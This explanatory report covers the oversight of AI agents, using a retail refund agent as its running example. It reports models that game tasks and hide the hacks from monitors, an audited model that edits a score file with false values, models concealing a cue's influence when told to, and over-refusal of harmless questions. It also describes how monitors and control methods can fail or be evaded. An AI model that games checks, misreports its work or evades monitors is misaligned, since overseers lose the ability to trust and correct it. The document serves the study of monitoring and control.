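- The models became slightly less willing to answer harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program). The drop was under 2 points for the two larger models and greater for the smallest. For a working agent, refusals like these would add to the disruption rate.
- A longer and more detailed safety instruction made the models safer but also more restrictive, and they turned down more harmless requests.
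- Insertions in the middle or at the end of the reasoning worked less well than insertions at the start. The researchers suspect that a model becomes harder to redirect once it has reasoned for a while along the wrong path.

The last of these matters most for correcting an agent only when necessary, because a correction has to come after the error, when insertion is weakest. A sentence that the harness adds at the start of every run is a standing instruction, which the retailer could put in the prompt in much the same form. On the constraint-following test, insertion beat a plain prompt by as much as 6.7 points but beat a reminder in the prompt by only 1.9.

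In one version, which was closer to a real correction, a second model read the reasoning and revised it where it seemed unsafe. This sometimes worked better than the fixed sentences, but it required running another model. All these tests measured single answers, not long runs with tools, so they don't show how often an edit would fix a failing run or harm a good one.

A retailer could test this on its own agent, but it would need the right comparison, because any extra sentence might change what a model does, whatever the sentence says. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026), a study of how reasoning models interpret words like "some" and "or", controls for this by inserting a sentence of exactly the same length that only recommends careful, step-by-step reasoning. The retailer could compare "I should open the photo before deciding" with an equally long sentence about working carefully. If both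 have the same effect, the content of the correction isn't what helped.

Editing also makes the reasoning harder to interpret as evidence. If the harness wrote "I should open the photo", a monitor can't use that sentence to tell what the agent would have done without it. The harness therefore needs to record which sentences it added and show that record to the monitor. The retailer may not be able to edit the reasoning at all, since most providers of closed models don't let customers write into it. *Thinking Intervention* advises providers to be careful about allowing this, because attackers could use the same access to bypass a model's safety training.

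### Training the reasoning to predict the result

Anwar and colleagues propose training that rewards a model when its chain of thought makes its output easier to predict. The quantity rewarded is conditional mutual information, which is how much the reasoning reveals about the output beyond what the prompt already reveals. The training does not reward approved thoughts or penalise suspect ones.

To estimate it, the researchers have the model attempt the same prompt several times. They take each output and ask how probable the model finds it after the reasoning that actually preceded it, compared with the average over all the sampled chains of thought. Leaving aside an adjustment for length, the reward for attempt *i* is

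log [ P(output *i* | reasoning *i*) / average over *k* of P(output *i* | reasoning *k*) ].

Suppose the refund agent handles one claim four times and refuses it once. The probability of a refusal is 0.9 after the reasoning in that attempt and 0.1 after the reasoning in each of the other three. The average is 0.3, so the reward is log(0.9/0.3), or about 1.1. If all four chains of thought were so vague that the probability of a refusal was 0.3 after each of them, the reward would be log 1, or zero.

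Two additions make the method more robust. The researchers cap the reward for the most informative quarter of the reasoning, so that training concentrates on the rest. They also penalise the agent if it begins to respond differently to the same prompt and reasoning. Without this penalty, the agent could learn to write "the lamp is blue" whenever it was about to refuse. Its reasoning would then predict its decisions perfectly, but no human reader would understand it.

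The method needs no monitor and no labels for good or bad behaviour, so training never exposes the model to a particular monitor to evade. Anwar and colleagues applied it to the programming model they had taught to hide its hacks, with these results.

| | Before | After, with the constraint | After, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that hacked the task | 86.3% | 26.6% | 10.7% |
| Attempts that solved it properly | 11.2% | 48.6% | 20.7% |
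| Hacks that the monitor flagged | 1.4% | 37.4% | 54.5% |
| Other attempts that it flagged | 2.9% | 3.9% | 20.1% |

Before the extra training, about 85% of all attempts were hacks that the monitor missed. Training with the constraint greatly reduced this, to about 17%, which is still too high to leave the model unsupervised. Training without the constraint made the model hack even less often, but mostly because it gave ordinary wrong answers instead, and the monitor raised many more false alarms.

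Most of the improvement came from the model behaving better rather than confessing more. The researchers showed this by swapping the reasoning between models. The original model wrote correct code 12.0% of the time after its own reasoning and 47.6% after the retrained model's reasoning. The retrained model had learned to reason towards honest solutions, which the original model could already write when given suitable reasoning. So although the training only targets informative reasoning, it can change an agent's decisions, and a retailer that used it would have to retest the agent's refunds as well as its explanations.

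The support agent's denials of product defects also fell, from 55.6% to 24.5%, and the monitor recognised 93.1% of those that remained. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model to reason more briefly, which saves money but leaves out steps. On difficult science questions, the new training restored 56.3% of the lost monitorability and kept 80.2% of the savings. On competition mathematics, it restored only 23.6% of the lost monitorability.

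The gains were smaller with models that nobody had tampered with. Monitors became better at predicting from the reasoning whether an answer would be unsafe. On one benchmark, their average accuracy on safe and unsafe answers rose from 63.8% to 74.6% with one monitor and from 60.5% to 70.2% with another. The chain of thought sometimes became much longer, roughly doubling on a test of ethical judgements, so the retailer would pay for more text and wait longer for it.

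Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that they mostly repaired damage they had caused themselves, and that nobody has yet shown that the method works on concealment that arises naturally in a stronger agent. It is also unclear whether the gains would persist after further training.

The objective also has a gap, because reasoning can predict a decision without revealing what caused it. If the refund agent writes that a claim meets the policy and then approves it, the approval is easy to predict from the text, even if the customer's loyalty card was the deciding factor. Because the method rewards only prediction, it gives the agent no reason to mention the card. Bürger and colleagues studied medical models with this kind of fault, and making the diagnoses more predictable would not necessarily have fixed it.

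### Keeping graders away from the reasoning

Given these risks, OpenAI tries not to let its graders, the models that score runs during training, judge the chain of thought. This is hard to guarantee. OpenAI built a system to detect such grading, scanned its past training and found that graders had received the reasoning in some runs for recent models. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines the company's account. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the grader that received the reasoning had scored 1.5% of the training runs in question.

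OpenAI concluded that this had probably done little harm. The graders' access to the reasoning had no easily measurable effect on their scores, and monitorability stayed fairly constant over the affected stages. OpenAI also repeated the training of another model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found no effect on its monitorability score, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

The reviewer at Redwood mostly agrees, and says this evidence removes about 80% of the concern the news would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern is about rare thoughts. If the model mentioned a dangerous goal in 0.1% of the affected runs, and the grader marked it down only in those, that would be about 15 training runs in a million. (The review multiplies the same percentages and gets a figure ten times higher.) The model might learn to stop mentioning the goal without any change in the average scores.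 A leading company does so much reinforcement learning that even a tiny fraction of it could exceed the amount used in most published research on this question. The reviewer thinks it unlikely, at perhaps 3%, that the models learned to suppress such thoughts.

Anthropic has had similar lapses. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed the reasoning to the reward signal in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and that the same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Opus 4.6 had already suffered from a separate error, which touched fewer than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. With the earlier Opus 4, the cause seems to have been that Anthropic had not decided whether it wanted to avoid this kind of training. Anthropic disclosed all of these incidents,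 and its own risk assessment did not depend heavily on reading the reasoning. (The same post congratulated OpenAI on apparently avoiding the mistake, before OpenAI found its own lapses.)

Redwood Research suggests that somebody could have caught the larger error by looking at what the graders saw in 100 randomly chosen episodes. If 8% of episodes are affected, the chance that all 100 are unaffected is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. If only 0.01% are affected, that chance rises to 99%. An automatic check could cover far more episodes by changing only the chain of thought in each one and testing whether the score changes. A retailer that trains its own agent could run this check on whatever scoring it uses.

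### When only the output is graded

Training a model's final output might change its reasoning even if the grader never sees that reasoning, because the same parameters produce both. Suppose the retailer rewards the refund agent only for emails that sound careful and professional, and the agent learns not to tell customers that it never looked at their photo. It may then stop writing this in its reasoning too.

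Korbak and colleagues call this indirect pressure and identify two more ways it can arise. If people can see the reasoning while they rate the outputs, their ratings will partly reflect it, even if a reward model trained on those ratings is not given the reasoning. And if a developer uses a monitor to find cheating, fixes the training tasks that allowed it and trains again, this removes the cheating that the monitor could detect but leaves any that it missed. Over many rounds, this could favour models whose reasoning does not reveal their cheating. The retailer would run the same risk if it retrained its agent after every shortcut that the monitor caught.

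Anwar and colleagues cite 2026 experiments by Hadida and colleagues, which found that grading outputs alone can teach a model to obscure its reasoning, and that this habit can spread to tasks outside the training. The strength of the effect in commercial models is uncertain. In the Redwood post on Anthropic, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that Anthropic's models put noticeably less of their thinking into words than OpenAI's. He attributes this largely to ordinary training on outputs rather than to the accidents, because Anthropic's models don't sharply separate thinking from answering and sometimes do their thinking in the answer. He offers no measurements for this.

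In OpenAI's 2025 tests, reinforcement learning did not noticeably reduce monitorability, which suggests that spillover was weak in its models at the time. That result is less reassuring given that GPT-6 Astra became harder to monitor, even though OpenAI believes it put no significant direct pressure on the model's reasoning. Spillover is one of several possible causes.

The reviewer of OpenAI's lapses therefore thinks it would be a mistake to concentrate only on keeping graders away from the reasoning. Spillover and the common practice of training new models on text from older ones may each matter more than a small amount of accidental grading. Such training can pass on any habit of leaving things out of the reasoning. If a retailer fine-tunes its refund agent on transcripts from last year's agent, the new agent could pick up this habit even if the retailer has never graded any reasoning.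 The retailer can check for this by giving the agent claims with photos that won't load, before and after each round of training, and counting how often the agent skips the photo check and how often its reasoning mentions skipping it.

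## Overseeing reasoning that is never written down

Counting how often the refund agent mentions skipping a photo is useful only if the agent writes down its reasoning. GPT-6 Astra already writes little or nothing before some of its actions, and some newer designs let a model do much more of its reasoning without words. An overseer then has less to read and must find other evidence or make the agent produce some.

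### How a model can reason without words

An ordinary model writes a token by passing the text so far through a stack of layers to produce a hidden state, a long array of numbers. It converts this array into one token, adds the token to the text and repeats the process. Coconut, the method Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues introduced in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024), skips the conversion and feeds the last hidden state straight back into the model as its next input. They call this state a continuous thought.

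A continuous thought can represent several possible next steps, whereas a word commits the model to one. A refund agent could in principle consider both "broken in the post" and "broken by the customer" until the photo showed which was right. Hao and colleagues report that their model explored alternatives side by side and did better than written reasoning on some logic problems that need a lot of search. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes a related method, CODI, which trains a model to match the hidden states of a teacher that reasons in words. That paper's experiments used models of at most 4 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence of how either method would work in a large agent.

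Looped models keep the words but do more computation before each one. An ordinary model with *L* layers runs each layer once per token. A looped model runs the same stack *T* times, so

effective depth = *L* × *T*.

Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, an open model from ByteDance, has 48 layers and normally runs them four times, so each token goes through 192 layers of computation. Some other models repeat only their middle layers.

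Raschka (2026) explains in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* that a looped model can still write a chain of thought, with extra computation before each token. The loops' intermediate results never become text, but Kahn (2026) overstates this in a Fortune article on Astra's design by writing that the final answer is a looped model's only output in natural language. The number of loops limits how much the model can work out between tokens. A looped refund agent might reconcile two vouchers before writing a word, but it would still have to write something to work through a claim with enough dependent steps.

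### What developers gain, and who uses it

Looping mainly saves memory. According to Raschka, using a stack of 22 layers twice takes about half as much memory for layer parameters as using 44 separate layers, with about the same computation per token. In experiments he describes, reusing layers improved performance on multi-step mathematics but did not increase the number of facts a model could store.

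Estimates of how much computation looped models save vary widely. Kahn cites studies in which they matched ordinary models with 50% to 90% less computing power. Raschka cites a September 2026 comparison that estimated a saving of 6.8% to 18% in training compute when the compute per token, the number of parameters and the memory for earlier tokens were roughly equal. The lower estimate is probably the better guide for a developer choosing between two designs on the same budget. Kahn also notes that hidden reasoning is commercially attractive because it leaves no written reasoning for competitors to train their models on.

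The most important agent that may already use looping is GPT-6 Astra. The technology publication The Information reported shortly before the model's release that it does. Kahn repeats this as fact and adds that OpenAI researchers said they had limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible. Raschka thinks the report is very likely right but notes that OpenAI had not officially confirmed it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has said publicly only that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, which would also fit an ordinary model with more layers. None of these sources suggests that Astra replaces its words with continuous thoughts.

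The blog post *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* (2026) argues that a 32-layer model looped twice should be no harder to monitor than a 64-layer model that runs once. But a developer might be able to add loops to a finished model, while adding layers is not easy. One research model ran with 64 loops after training mostly with fewer. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research therefore asked OpenAI whether Astra has a "dial" for increasing the number of loops. More loops may not be worthwhile, though. The developers of Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small looped model, stopped at two because a third slowed training and brought little improvement.

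### What extra loops did to monitoring

Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, tested what happens when a model does more unwritten computation. They ran two Ouro models, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, at four loops (the default), six and eight. Each model's parameters stayed the same, so only the amount of unwritten computation changed.

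The models answered questions from eight sets. In five sets, the prompt included the correct answer, presented as the user's guess. In the other three, it included a relevant condition, such as a user preference. Another model, the monitor, judged whether the response showed that this cue had influenced the answer. As in OpenAI's intervention tests, the score compares how often the monitor found the influence with how often the cue must have affected the answer. The table gives the average score in percent at four loops and then at eight. "Told to conceal" means the prompt told the model not to reveal the cue's influence.

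| The monitor reads | 1.4B, ordinary prompt | 1.4B, told to conceal | 2.6B, ordinary prompt | 2.6B, told to conceal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 33.0 → 16.9 | 20.5 → 13.9 | 35.9 → 37.3 | 21.6 → 21.8 |
| Reasoning only | 71.0 → 68.8 | 63.4 → 57.5 | 72.2 → 71.9 | 64.3 → 59.6 |
| Both | 73.5 → 71.3 | 64.9 → 62.8 | 74.7 → 74.8 | 66.5 → 62.2 |

With ordinary prompts, doubling the loops barely changed the score of a monitor that read the reasoning. With prompts that called for concealment, its score fell by about 5 or 6 points. Changes on some tasks were much larger than these averages. For the smaller model under concealment, the score fell from 77.9% to 41.8% on logic puzzles and from 40.8% to 23.6% on science questions, but rose from 39.4% to 59.3% on health questions. For the larger model, the score on logic puzzles rose at six loops and then fell at eight.

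In one puzzle, the model had to match five students to five book chapters. At four loops, it wrote that it was aiming for the user's guess. At six, it treated the guess as a check on its own work, and at eight, it gave the same answer without mentioning the guess. Wang and colleagues found that neither lower accuracy nor shorter reasoning explained the declines, but they could not determine the cause. Running the models at six or eight loops, outside their default setting, might also affect what they write.

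A looped design alone does not seem to make a model hard to monitor. With ordinary prompts and a monitor that read the model's reasoning, the looped Nanbeige4.2-3B averaged 81.4%, while six non-looped models of similar size or depth scored between 66.1% and 76.9%. The models also differ in training, so the comparison is loose. Warning the models about a monitor and telling them to evade it raised the average for all seven, probably because they discussed the evasion in their reasoning.

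### Why the final answer revealed so little

In this study, the "action" was the text of the final answer, often a single letter. A correct letter looks the same whether the model worked it out or copied the user's guess. On the logic puzzles, a monitor that read only the Ouro models' answers never scored above 5%.

The prompts for the preference, law and general-knowledge questions asked the model to explain its answer, and the answer could reveal more when it did. With more loops, the smaller model sometimes left out the explanation. Its final answer to one question about a morning routine shrank from 156 tokens to 6. Across the preference questions, the answer-only score fell from 46.2% to 2.6%, while the reasoning still revealed the cue every time.

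An agent's actions usually contain more evidence than a single-letter answer. A refund has an amount, a recipient and an order number, and the record shows which tools the agent called beforehand. An overseer can see that an £80 refund is wrong without knowing why the agent chose that amount, whereas the monitors in this study had to identify the reason for an answer that might be correct. Wang and colleagues left out agent and coding tasks because they were too hard for current open looped models, so the low monitoring scores for answers are weak evidence of how well a monitor would catch bad tool calls.

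The low scores matter more when the agent's action amounts to a yes or no. Approving the £60 claim for the lamp looks the same whether the agent judged the damage from the photo or took the customer's word for it.

### Reading the activations

If the text and the actions don't show how the agent reached a decision, an overseer may be able to look inside the model. The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier trained on labelled examples to detect one thing, chosen in advance, from the model's activations. Esakkiraja and colleagues, for example, trained one to predict tool calls. Researchers validate a probe on examples it has not seen, and sometimes also alter the activations to see whether the model's behaviour changes.

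A probe detects only what it was trained to find. It may also pick up information that the model holds but does not use, and Han and colleagues found that a successful readout need not reflect the model's eventual choice. The retailer could train a probe to detect unverified damage claims, but it would first need labelled runs, some where the agent checked the damage and some where it did not.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed a method that doesn't require choosing a concept in advance. Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, finds words that the model is disposed to say, now or later, even if it never says them. For each layer ℓ they calculate

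*J*ℓ = average of ∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(ℓ, *t*).

Here *h*(ℓ, *t*) is the hidden state at layer ℓ and position *t* in the text, and *h*(final, *t*′) is the last layer's state at the same or a later position. The fraction measures how much a small change in the first would shift the second. Averaging over positions and 1,000 prompts keeps the general tendency and removes effects specific to one context. To read a hidden state, the researchers multiply it by *J*ℓ and apply the model's usual conversion from hidden states to words, which produces a ranked list of words.

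Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) tested whether the words found by the lens affect the model's answers. In one example, the researchers asked Claude how many legs the animal that spins webs has. "Spider" appeared in the lens, although neither the question nor the answer contains it. When they replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. This is stronger evidence than a probe's accuracy because it shows that the model was using what the lens had found. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model.

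The lens also revealed signs of misbehaviour. In one audit, Claude Opus 4.6 had to improve a system's performance score but edited the score file instead. The lens showed "manipulation" as it typed the false values. The researchers also tested a model that had been deliberately trained, in earlier work, to cheat on code. The lens showed words such as "fake" and "secretly" at the start of its responses to ordinary coding requests, but almost never showed them for a comparison model without that training.

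These cases show what the lens can find, but not how often it raises false alarms or misses problems in everyday use. The same word can also appear for different reasons. "Fake" appeared when a model invented a software bug, but also when a model correctly recognised planted search results and when one suspected that it was in a test. Because the lens lists concepts without showing how they relate, an overseer who saw "fraud" in the refund agent's list could not tell whether the agent was planning a fraud or suspected the customer of one.

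It has other gaps:

- It names only concepts that correspond to a single token, and some of its lists make no sense to a reader. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of such methods, also notes that it works best within a certain range of layers.
- It can miss reasoning that has become automatic. When the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French", Claude named the wrong language but went on writing fluent Spanish. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a well-practised form of misbehaviour might bypass the lens in the same way.
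- They tested it on Claude models, which Anthropic describes as making a single pass through the network for each step. The results therefore don't show how well it would work on a looped model or on continuous thoughts.

A retailer can use either method only if it has access to the model's activations, which in practice usually means running an open-weight model.

### Actions, activations or a written account

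Letting an agent reason in its activations constrains it very little, but it deprives the overseer of evidence. The retailer can compensate by relying on the agent's actions, reading its activations, or requiring it to write something at a checkpoint.

Oversight based on an agent's actions works however the agent reasons. A rule that compares a refund with the price paid is as effective for a looped model as for one that writes out its reasoning. The harness can also hold a payment until the agent has opened the photo, but the agent may still misjudge what it sees, and neither the tool call nor the payment will show the mistake.

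Activations can provide a warning before the agent acts, and they don't depend on what it chooses to write. But the lens is ambiguous and probes are narrow, so a warning is better used to flag a payment for closer inspection than to block it.

Requiring a written account only at a checkpoint before an irreversible action leaves the agent free to reason as it likes until then. For example, before issuing a refund above £200, the agent would have to state what the customer paid, what the photo shows and which policy rule applies. The harness should hold the payment if the account is missing, because instructing the agent to write one may not be enough. The looped model that shortened its answers to a single letter had also been told to explain them.

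The main objection is that the agent may decide first and invent the reasons afterwards. Gurnee and colleagues identified Claude's preferences between pairs of outcomes, such as better animal welfare or cheaper food, and then began its answer for it with the option it had not preferred. Claude went on to argue for that option in 88% of cases, although the lens often showed "BUT" at that point. A persuasive account is therefore weak evidence of how the agent reached its decision.

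In the same experiment, when the researchers began the model's answer with a factual error, or with a choice that plainly contradicted another person's interests, the model argued for it only 3% of the time. It usually corrected itself or stopped. This suggests that the retailer should instead ask mainly for facts that it can check. If the agent writes that the customer paid £80, the harness can compare this with the order record, whether or not the figure guided the decision. The harness could also calculate the refund from the figures in the agent's account, so that the payment depends on them.

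Preparing a model to explain itself may also improve its decisions. Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 only on what it should write if somebody interrupted a task and asked it to reflect. In later tests without interruptions, its average dishonesty score in reports on fabricated software bugs fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers removed the related patterns from its activations, the score rose to 0.22. The improvement came from training, so it doesn't show that merely asking the refund agent to explain itself would make it more careful.

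Some claims cannot be settled by checkable facts alone. Deciding whether a crack looks like postal damage takes judgement, and for a large refund a supervisor would have to look at the photo as well as the agent's description. The agent's account can also be accurate but omit something that influenced its decision, such as the loyalty card. A supervisor could detect that only by comparing many claims.

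## Choosing the moment and the form of a correction

Suppose a supervisor opens the photo for the lamp claim, and it shows a lamp that the retailer has never sold. The £60 payment is still pending, so there is time to correct the agent. The supervisor could send the agent a note, replace the payment with another action, or take the claim away from it. They could also wait a few steps, hoping the agent notices the problem itself.

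### Seven ways to step in

The table lists the main forms of intervention, roughly from lightest to heaviest, with what each would mean for the lamp claim.

| Form | What the supervisor does | What it does to the agent's context | What it does to the agent's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Says that the run seems to be going wrong | Adds a message | The plan stands unless the agent reconsiders |
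| Question | Asks whether the photo shows the lamp on the order | Adds the question and the agent's own answer | The plan pauses, and the wording hints at the problem |
| Replaced action | Opens the photo instead of paying | Adds the result of an action the agent did not choose | The agent plans its next step from that result |
| Block with a reason | Refuses the payment and names the rule it breaks | Adds a refusal | The agent has to find another route |
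| Rollback | Undoes the last action and lets the agent try again | Removes the action and its result | The agent chooses again, and may choose the same thing |
| Takeover | Settles the claim by hand | Adds nothing, or a record of the supervisor's work if the agent resumes | The supervisor's plan replaces the agent's |
| Stop | Ends the run | Adds nothing | The plan ends with the task unfinished |

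The order of the middle options is debatable. Blocking an action leaves the agent free to choose its next one, which replacing the action doesn't, but it also leaves a step of the agent's plan undone. A good replacement completes the step, so the agent can move on.

Vasudev and colleagues measured how warnings and rollbacks affect an agent's success, and *ReplayRCA* does the same for replaced actions. The rows on questions, blocks, takeovers and stops are based on reasoning about what an agent would probably do, so a retailer should not treat them as measured results.

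Rollback works for lookups, drafts and database changes that the harness can reverse, but not for a refund that has reached the customer's card. Mistakes in the reversible steps also do the least harm, so the supervisor could often just wait.

The text of an intervention may matter as well as its form. When Vasudev and colleagues removed the text from their interventions on HotPotQA, GLM-4.7 did about 2 points worse with both rollbacks and warnings. Qwen-3-8B did 1 point worse with rollbacks but 2.3 points better with warnings, perhaps because the text had distracted it. These differences are small for a test of 100 questions. Qwen-3-8B also scored 52.0% with silent warnings and 57.0% with no intervention, although a warning without text should have no effect on the agent. Either the silent warnings disturbed the agent in some other way or chance explains much of the variation.

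### How long to wait

Agents in *When to Intervene?* fixed about half of their errors without help. They typically recognised an error about one step after making it, and the median time from error to repair was two steps in desktop tasks and three in web tasks.

Given these medians, a supervisor who waits a few steps before correcting an error avoids many needless interruptions and can focus on errors that are more likely to persist. In desktop tasks, the agents eventually repaired 54.8% of their errors, and they made at least half of those repairs within two steps. If an error remains after two steps, the chance that the agent will ever fix it therefore drops from 55% to at most about 38%. In web tasks, the chance drops from 33% to at most about 20% for errors that remain after three steps. Both estimates assume that the repairs with known timing are typical of the rest.

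Waiting much longer is harder to justify, because some repairs took as many as 78 steps. Partial repair also seems to help little. Runs in which the agent fixed only some of its errors succeeded 18.0% of the time, about as often as runs in which it fixed none.

A supervisor might instead try to predict which errors will persist. ReCoF is a predictor trained to do this when an error occurs, using the task and up to five recent steps. Depending on the agent, it identified 59% to 75% of the errors that the agent would fail to fix, and about 70% of the errors it marked as persistent did persist. That is useful but far from reliable, and the predictor was tested on errors that were already known, which a supervisor would have to detect first.

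Simply delaying rollbacks also worked about as well as predicting failure in the HotPotQA experiments. Qwen-3-8B scored 53.0% when rollbacks were allowed only after the fifth step. Vasudev and colleagues tried six thresholds for their critic, from a 40% to a 90% estimated chance of failure, and the best scored 54%. Both scores were below the 57.0% that the agent reached on its own.

This applies only while the error is reversible. If the refund agent opens the wrong order, it will probably notice that the items don't match, having lost only a step. But if it is about to pay the wrong amount, no later step can repair the mistake, so the last good moment to intervene is while the payment is pending.

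### Measuring one replaced action against a placebo

*ReplayRCA* tests this kind of last-moment correction in a simulated back office of an online retailer, where the work is much like the refund agent's. In one type of task, a customer asks for compensation for late deliveries. The agent has to find the current policy among outdated ones, deduct earlier refunds, leave out promotional orders and apply an annual cap. A program then checks every refund to the cent. The supervisor can use its one replacement before any refund, cancellation, email or stock adjustment, or before the agent declares the task complete.

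If the agent then succeeds, the supervisor doesn't necessarily deserve the credit, since the agent might have succeeded anyway on a second try. The researchers therefore restore the simulation to the moment before the action and run two comparisons from the same point. In one, the replacement goes ahead and the agent continues alone, five times over. In the other, the placebo, the agent's original action goes ahead and the agent again continues five times. The score, which they call causal repair, is

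causal repair = (successes with the replacement − successes with the original action) / 5.

As a placebo, the researchers restarted failed runs at random steps without correcting anything, and the agents succeeded 27.7% of the time. A score without this placebo would have counted those successes as repairs.

The score can also show that a correction did harm. In a second track, models read a finished run, learn that it failed, and choose any step to correct. In one such run, the agent had sent a customer an incomplete email about compensation. Nine of the 13 models rewrote the email. For seven of them, the agent then succeeded five times out of five, compared with one out of five with the original email, so the correction scored +80 points. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead raised the last refund from €2.66 to €12.26. The agent then failed all five times, compared with three successes out of five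 from the same point with its own refund, so the correction scored −60.

In the live track the researchers also subtract 5 points for every intervention, to represent the cost of interrupting.

### Five supervisors on 87 runs

The live test used 62 runs that were heading for failure and 25 that were heading for success, and the supervisors did not know which were which. The last column of the table shows an illustrative calculation of the net score if only 5% of runs were failing.

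| Supervisor | Net score, points | Repair of failing runs, before the cost | False alarms in 25 good runs | Net score at a 5% failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +29.1 | +45.5 | 2 | +2.4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +27.5 | +43.5 | 3 | +2.1 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +21.7 | +35.5 | 1 | +1.3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +19.7 | +32.9 | 8 | +0.6 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +18.1 | +30.6 | 3 | +0.7 |

Every supervisor stepped in on at least 59 of the 62 failing runs, but they were much less successful at choosing an action that would make the run succeed. The 95% intervals on the net scores are at least about 16 points wide, and the top two supervisors are too close to rank.

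These scores are much higher than a retailer should expect, because 71% of the runs were failing. To reweight them, take the average result on failing runs and on good runs, each after the cost of interruptions, and combine the two in the new proportions. Gemini 3.8 Flash interrupted 95% of failing runs and 8% of good ones, and its interventions changed the success of good runs by +0.8 points, so at a 5% failure rate it would score

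0.05 × (45.5 − 0.95 × 5) + 0.95 × (0.8 − 0.08 × 5) ≈ 2.4.

GPT-6 Luna interrupted every failing run and 32% of the good ones, which gives

0.05 × (32.9 − 5) + 0.95 × (0.8 − 0.32 × 5) ≈ 0.6.

About six in every seven of GPT-6 Luna's interventions would then be on runs that were fine. Its small positive score also depends on the +0.8 on good runs, which is a single extra success among all the continuations from those 25 runs and could easily be luck. Without it, GPT-6 Luna's score falls to about −0.1 and Gemini's to about 1.7.

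The calculation also assumes that ordinary failures resemble the ones in the test. The researchers kept only systematic failures, which the agent repeated in at least two of three fresh attempts and almost never avoided when its own action was replayed. An agent in everyday use also fails through bad luck, and the placebo would fix some of those failures too, so only part of the improvement could be credited to the correction.

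Another possible problem is that Qwen 3.8 Flash produced 18 of the 25 good runs and none of the failing ones, so a supervisor might have recognised its style and left it alone. To check this, the researchers added successful runs from the weaker agents, which the supervisors interrupted even less often (8% of the time, against 18% for Qwen's).

### Explaining a failure and preventing it

Four of the supervisors also took the after-the-fact test on the same 62 failing runs. Three did about equally well live and after the fact, but GPT-6.1 Sol scored +45.2 when it knew that a run had failed and +30.6 when it had to intervene live. The gap, calculated from unrounded scores, is 14.5 points (95% interval 5 to 23).

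The live test allowed interventions only before irreversible actions. This doesn't explain the gap, because in 90% of its after-the-fact answers, GPT-6.1 Sol chose a step where it could also have intervened live. Spending less effort on each decision might explain it, since GPT-6.1 Sol wrote about 3,500 tokens per diagnosis and 1,000 per live decision. But Gemini 3.8 Flash went from about 42,000 tokens to 5,900 and lost only 1.6 points.

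The more likely cause is that GPT-6.1 Sol used its one intervention too early and on the wrong kind of action. In 40% of the runs, it intervened before the step it later identified as the one to correct. In 81% of its interventions on failing runs, it made the agent read something, such as a document or an order. The other supervisors did this 41% to 48% of the time and otherwise redid the pending action. If the refund agent has mistaken the list price for the price paid, a supervisor can fix the error by changing the £80 payment to £65. If the supervisor instead makes the agent reopen the order record, the agent may misread the voucher again, and the supervisor will have no intervention left when the £80 payment comes up.

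Making the agent read is a good correction when it has skipped something altogether. In 17 of the 33 failures on tasks with images, the agent never opened an attachment. Across all 13 models in the after-the-fact test, corrections to these runs scored +50.2 on average, compared with +27.6 when the agent had looked at the images and still failed. For the lamp claim, replacing the payment with "open the photo" is probably enough if the agent never looked, but less likely to help if it looked and misjudged what it saw.

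A single replacement is also unlikely to fix several mistakes at once. The average repair was +73.5 points when the failed run was missing a refund and had a missing or incomplete email, but +13.4 when the run had at least three different kinds of fault. A takeover may work better for runs with that many faults, although *ReplayRCA* did not test one.

The gap between explaining and preventing failures appeared in one of four models, so it may not be common. Still, a supervisor may explain old failures very well and fail to prevent new ones, which is a reason to test it live before relying on it. A live test may also save money, since DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small open-weight model, came close to the top of the live ranking.

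### Why the false alarms did so little harm

In *ReplayRCA*, interventions on good runs raised their success by 0 to 0.8 points. The warnings and rollbacks of Vasudev and colleagues cut MiniMax-M2.1's success on HotPotQA by more than 25 points. Neither study isolates the reason, so the following explanations are untested.

A replacement action gives the agent concrete help that a generic warning doesn't. In most of the false alarms, the supervisor issued a refund or sent an email in place of the agent's own, and the agent still completed the task. The checking program requires exact amounts, so those replacements must usually have been right.

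Timing could matter too. The harm on HotPotQA came from interruptions in the first two steps. In the simulated back office, a supervisor has to wait for an irreversible action, and by then the agent has usually read the relevant records. The back-office agents also had more room to recover, with at least 80 steps and at most one interruption, compared with 15 steps and up to three interruptions on HotPotQA. The supervisors were also recent general-purpose models, while the critic had only 0.6 billion parameters.

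Part of the difference may come from how the researchers chose the good runs. They kept a successful run only if the agent succeeded at least four times out of five when they replayed its own action from the first checkpoint. This rule removes the fragile runs, which an interruption is most likely to spoil.

The evidence is also thin, because the five supervisors together made only 17 interventions on good runs. Even if all 17 had been harmless, the true disruption rate could be as high as about 16% per intervention. At a 5% failure rate, Gemini 3.8 Flash would still do more good than harm as long as its false alarms spoiled fewer than about 22% of the good runs they interrupted. That margin is fairly narrow for a retailer whose tasks are less forgiving than the simulation. Having the same supervisor give a generic warning at the same checkpoints would show how much the form of the correction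 matters.

### Letting the agent ask

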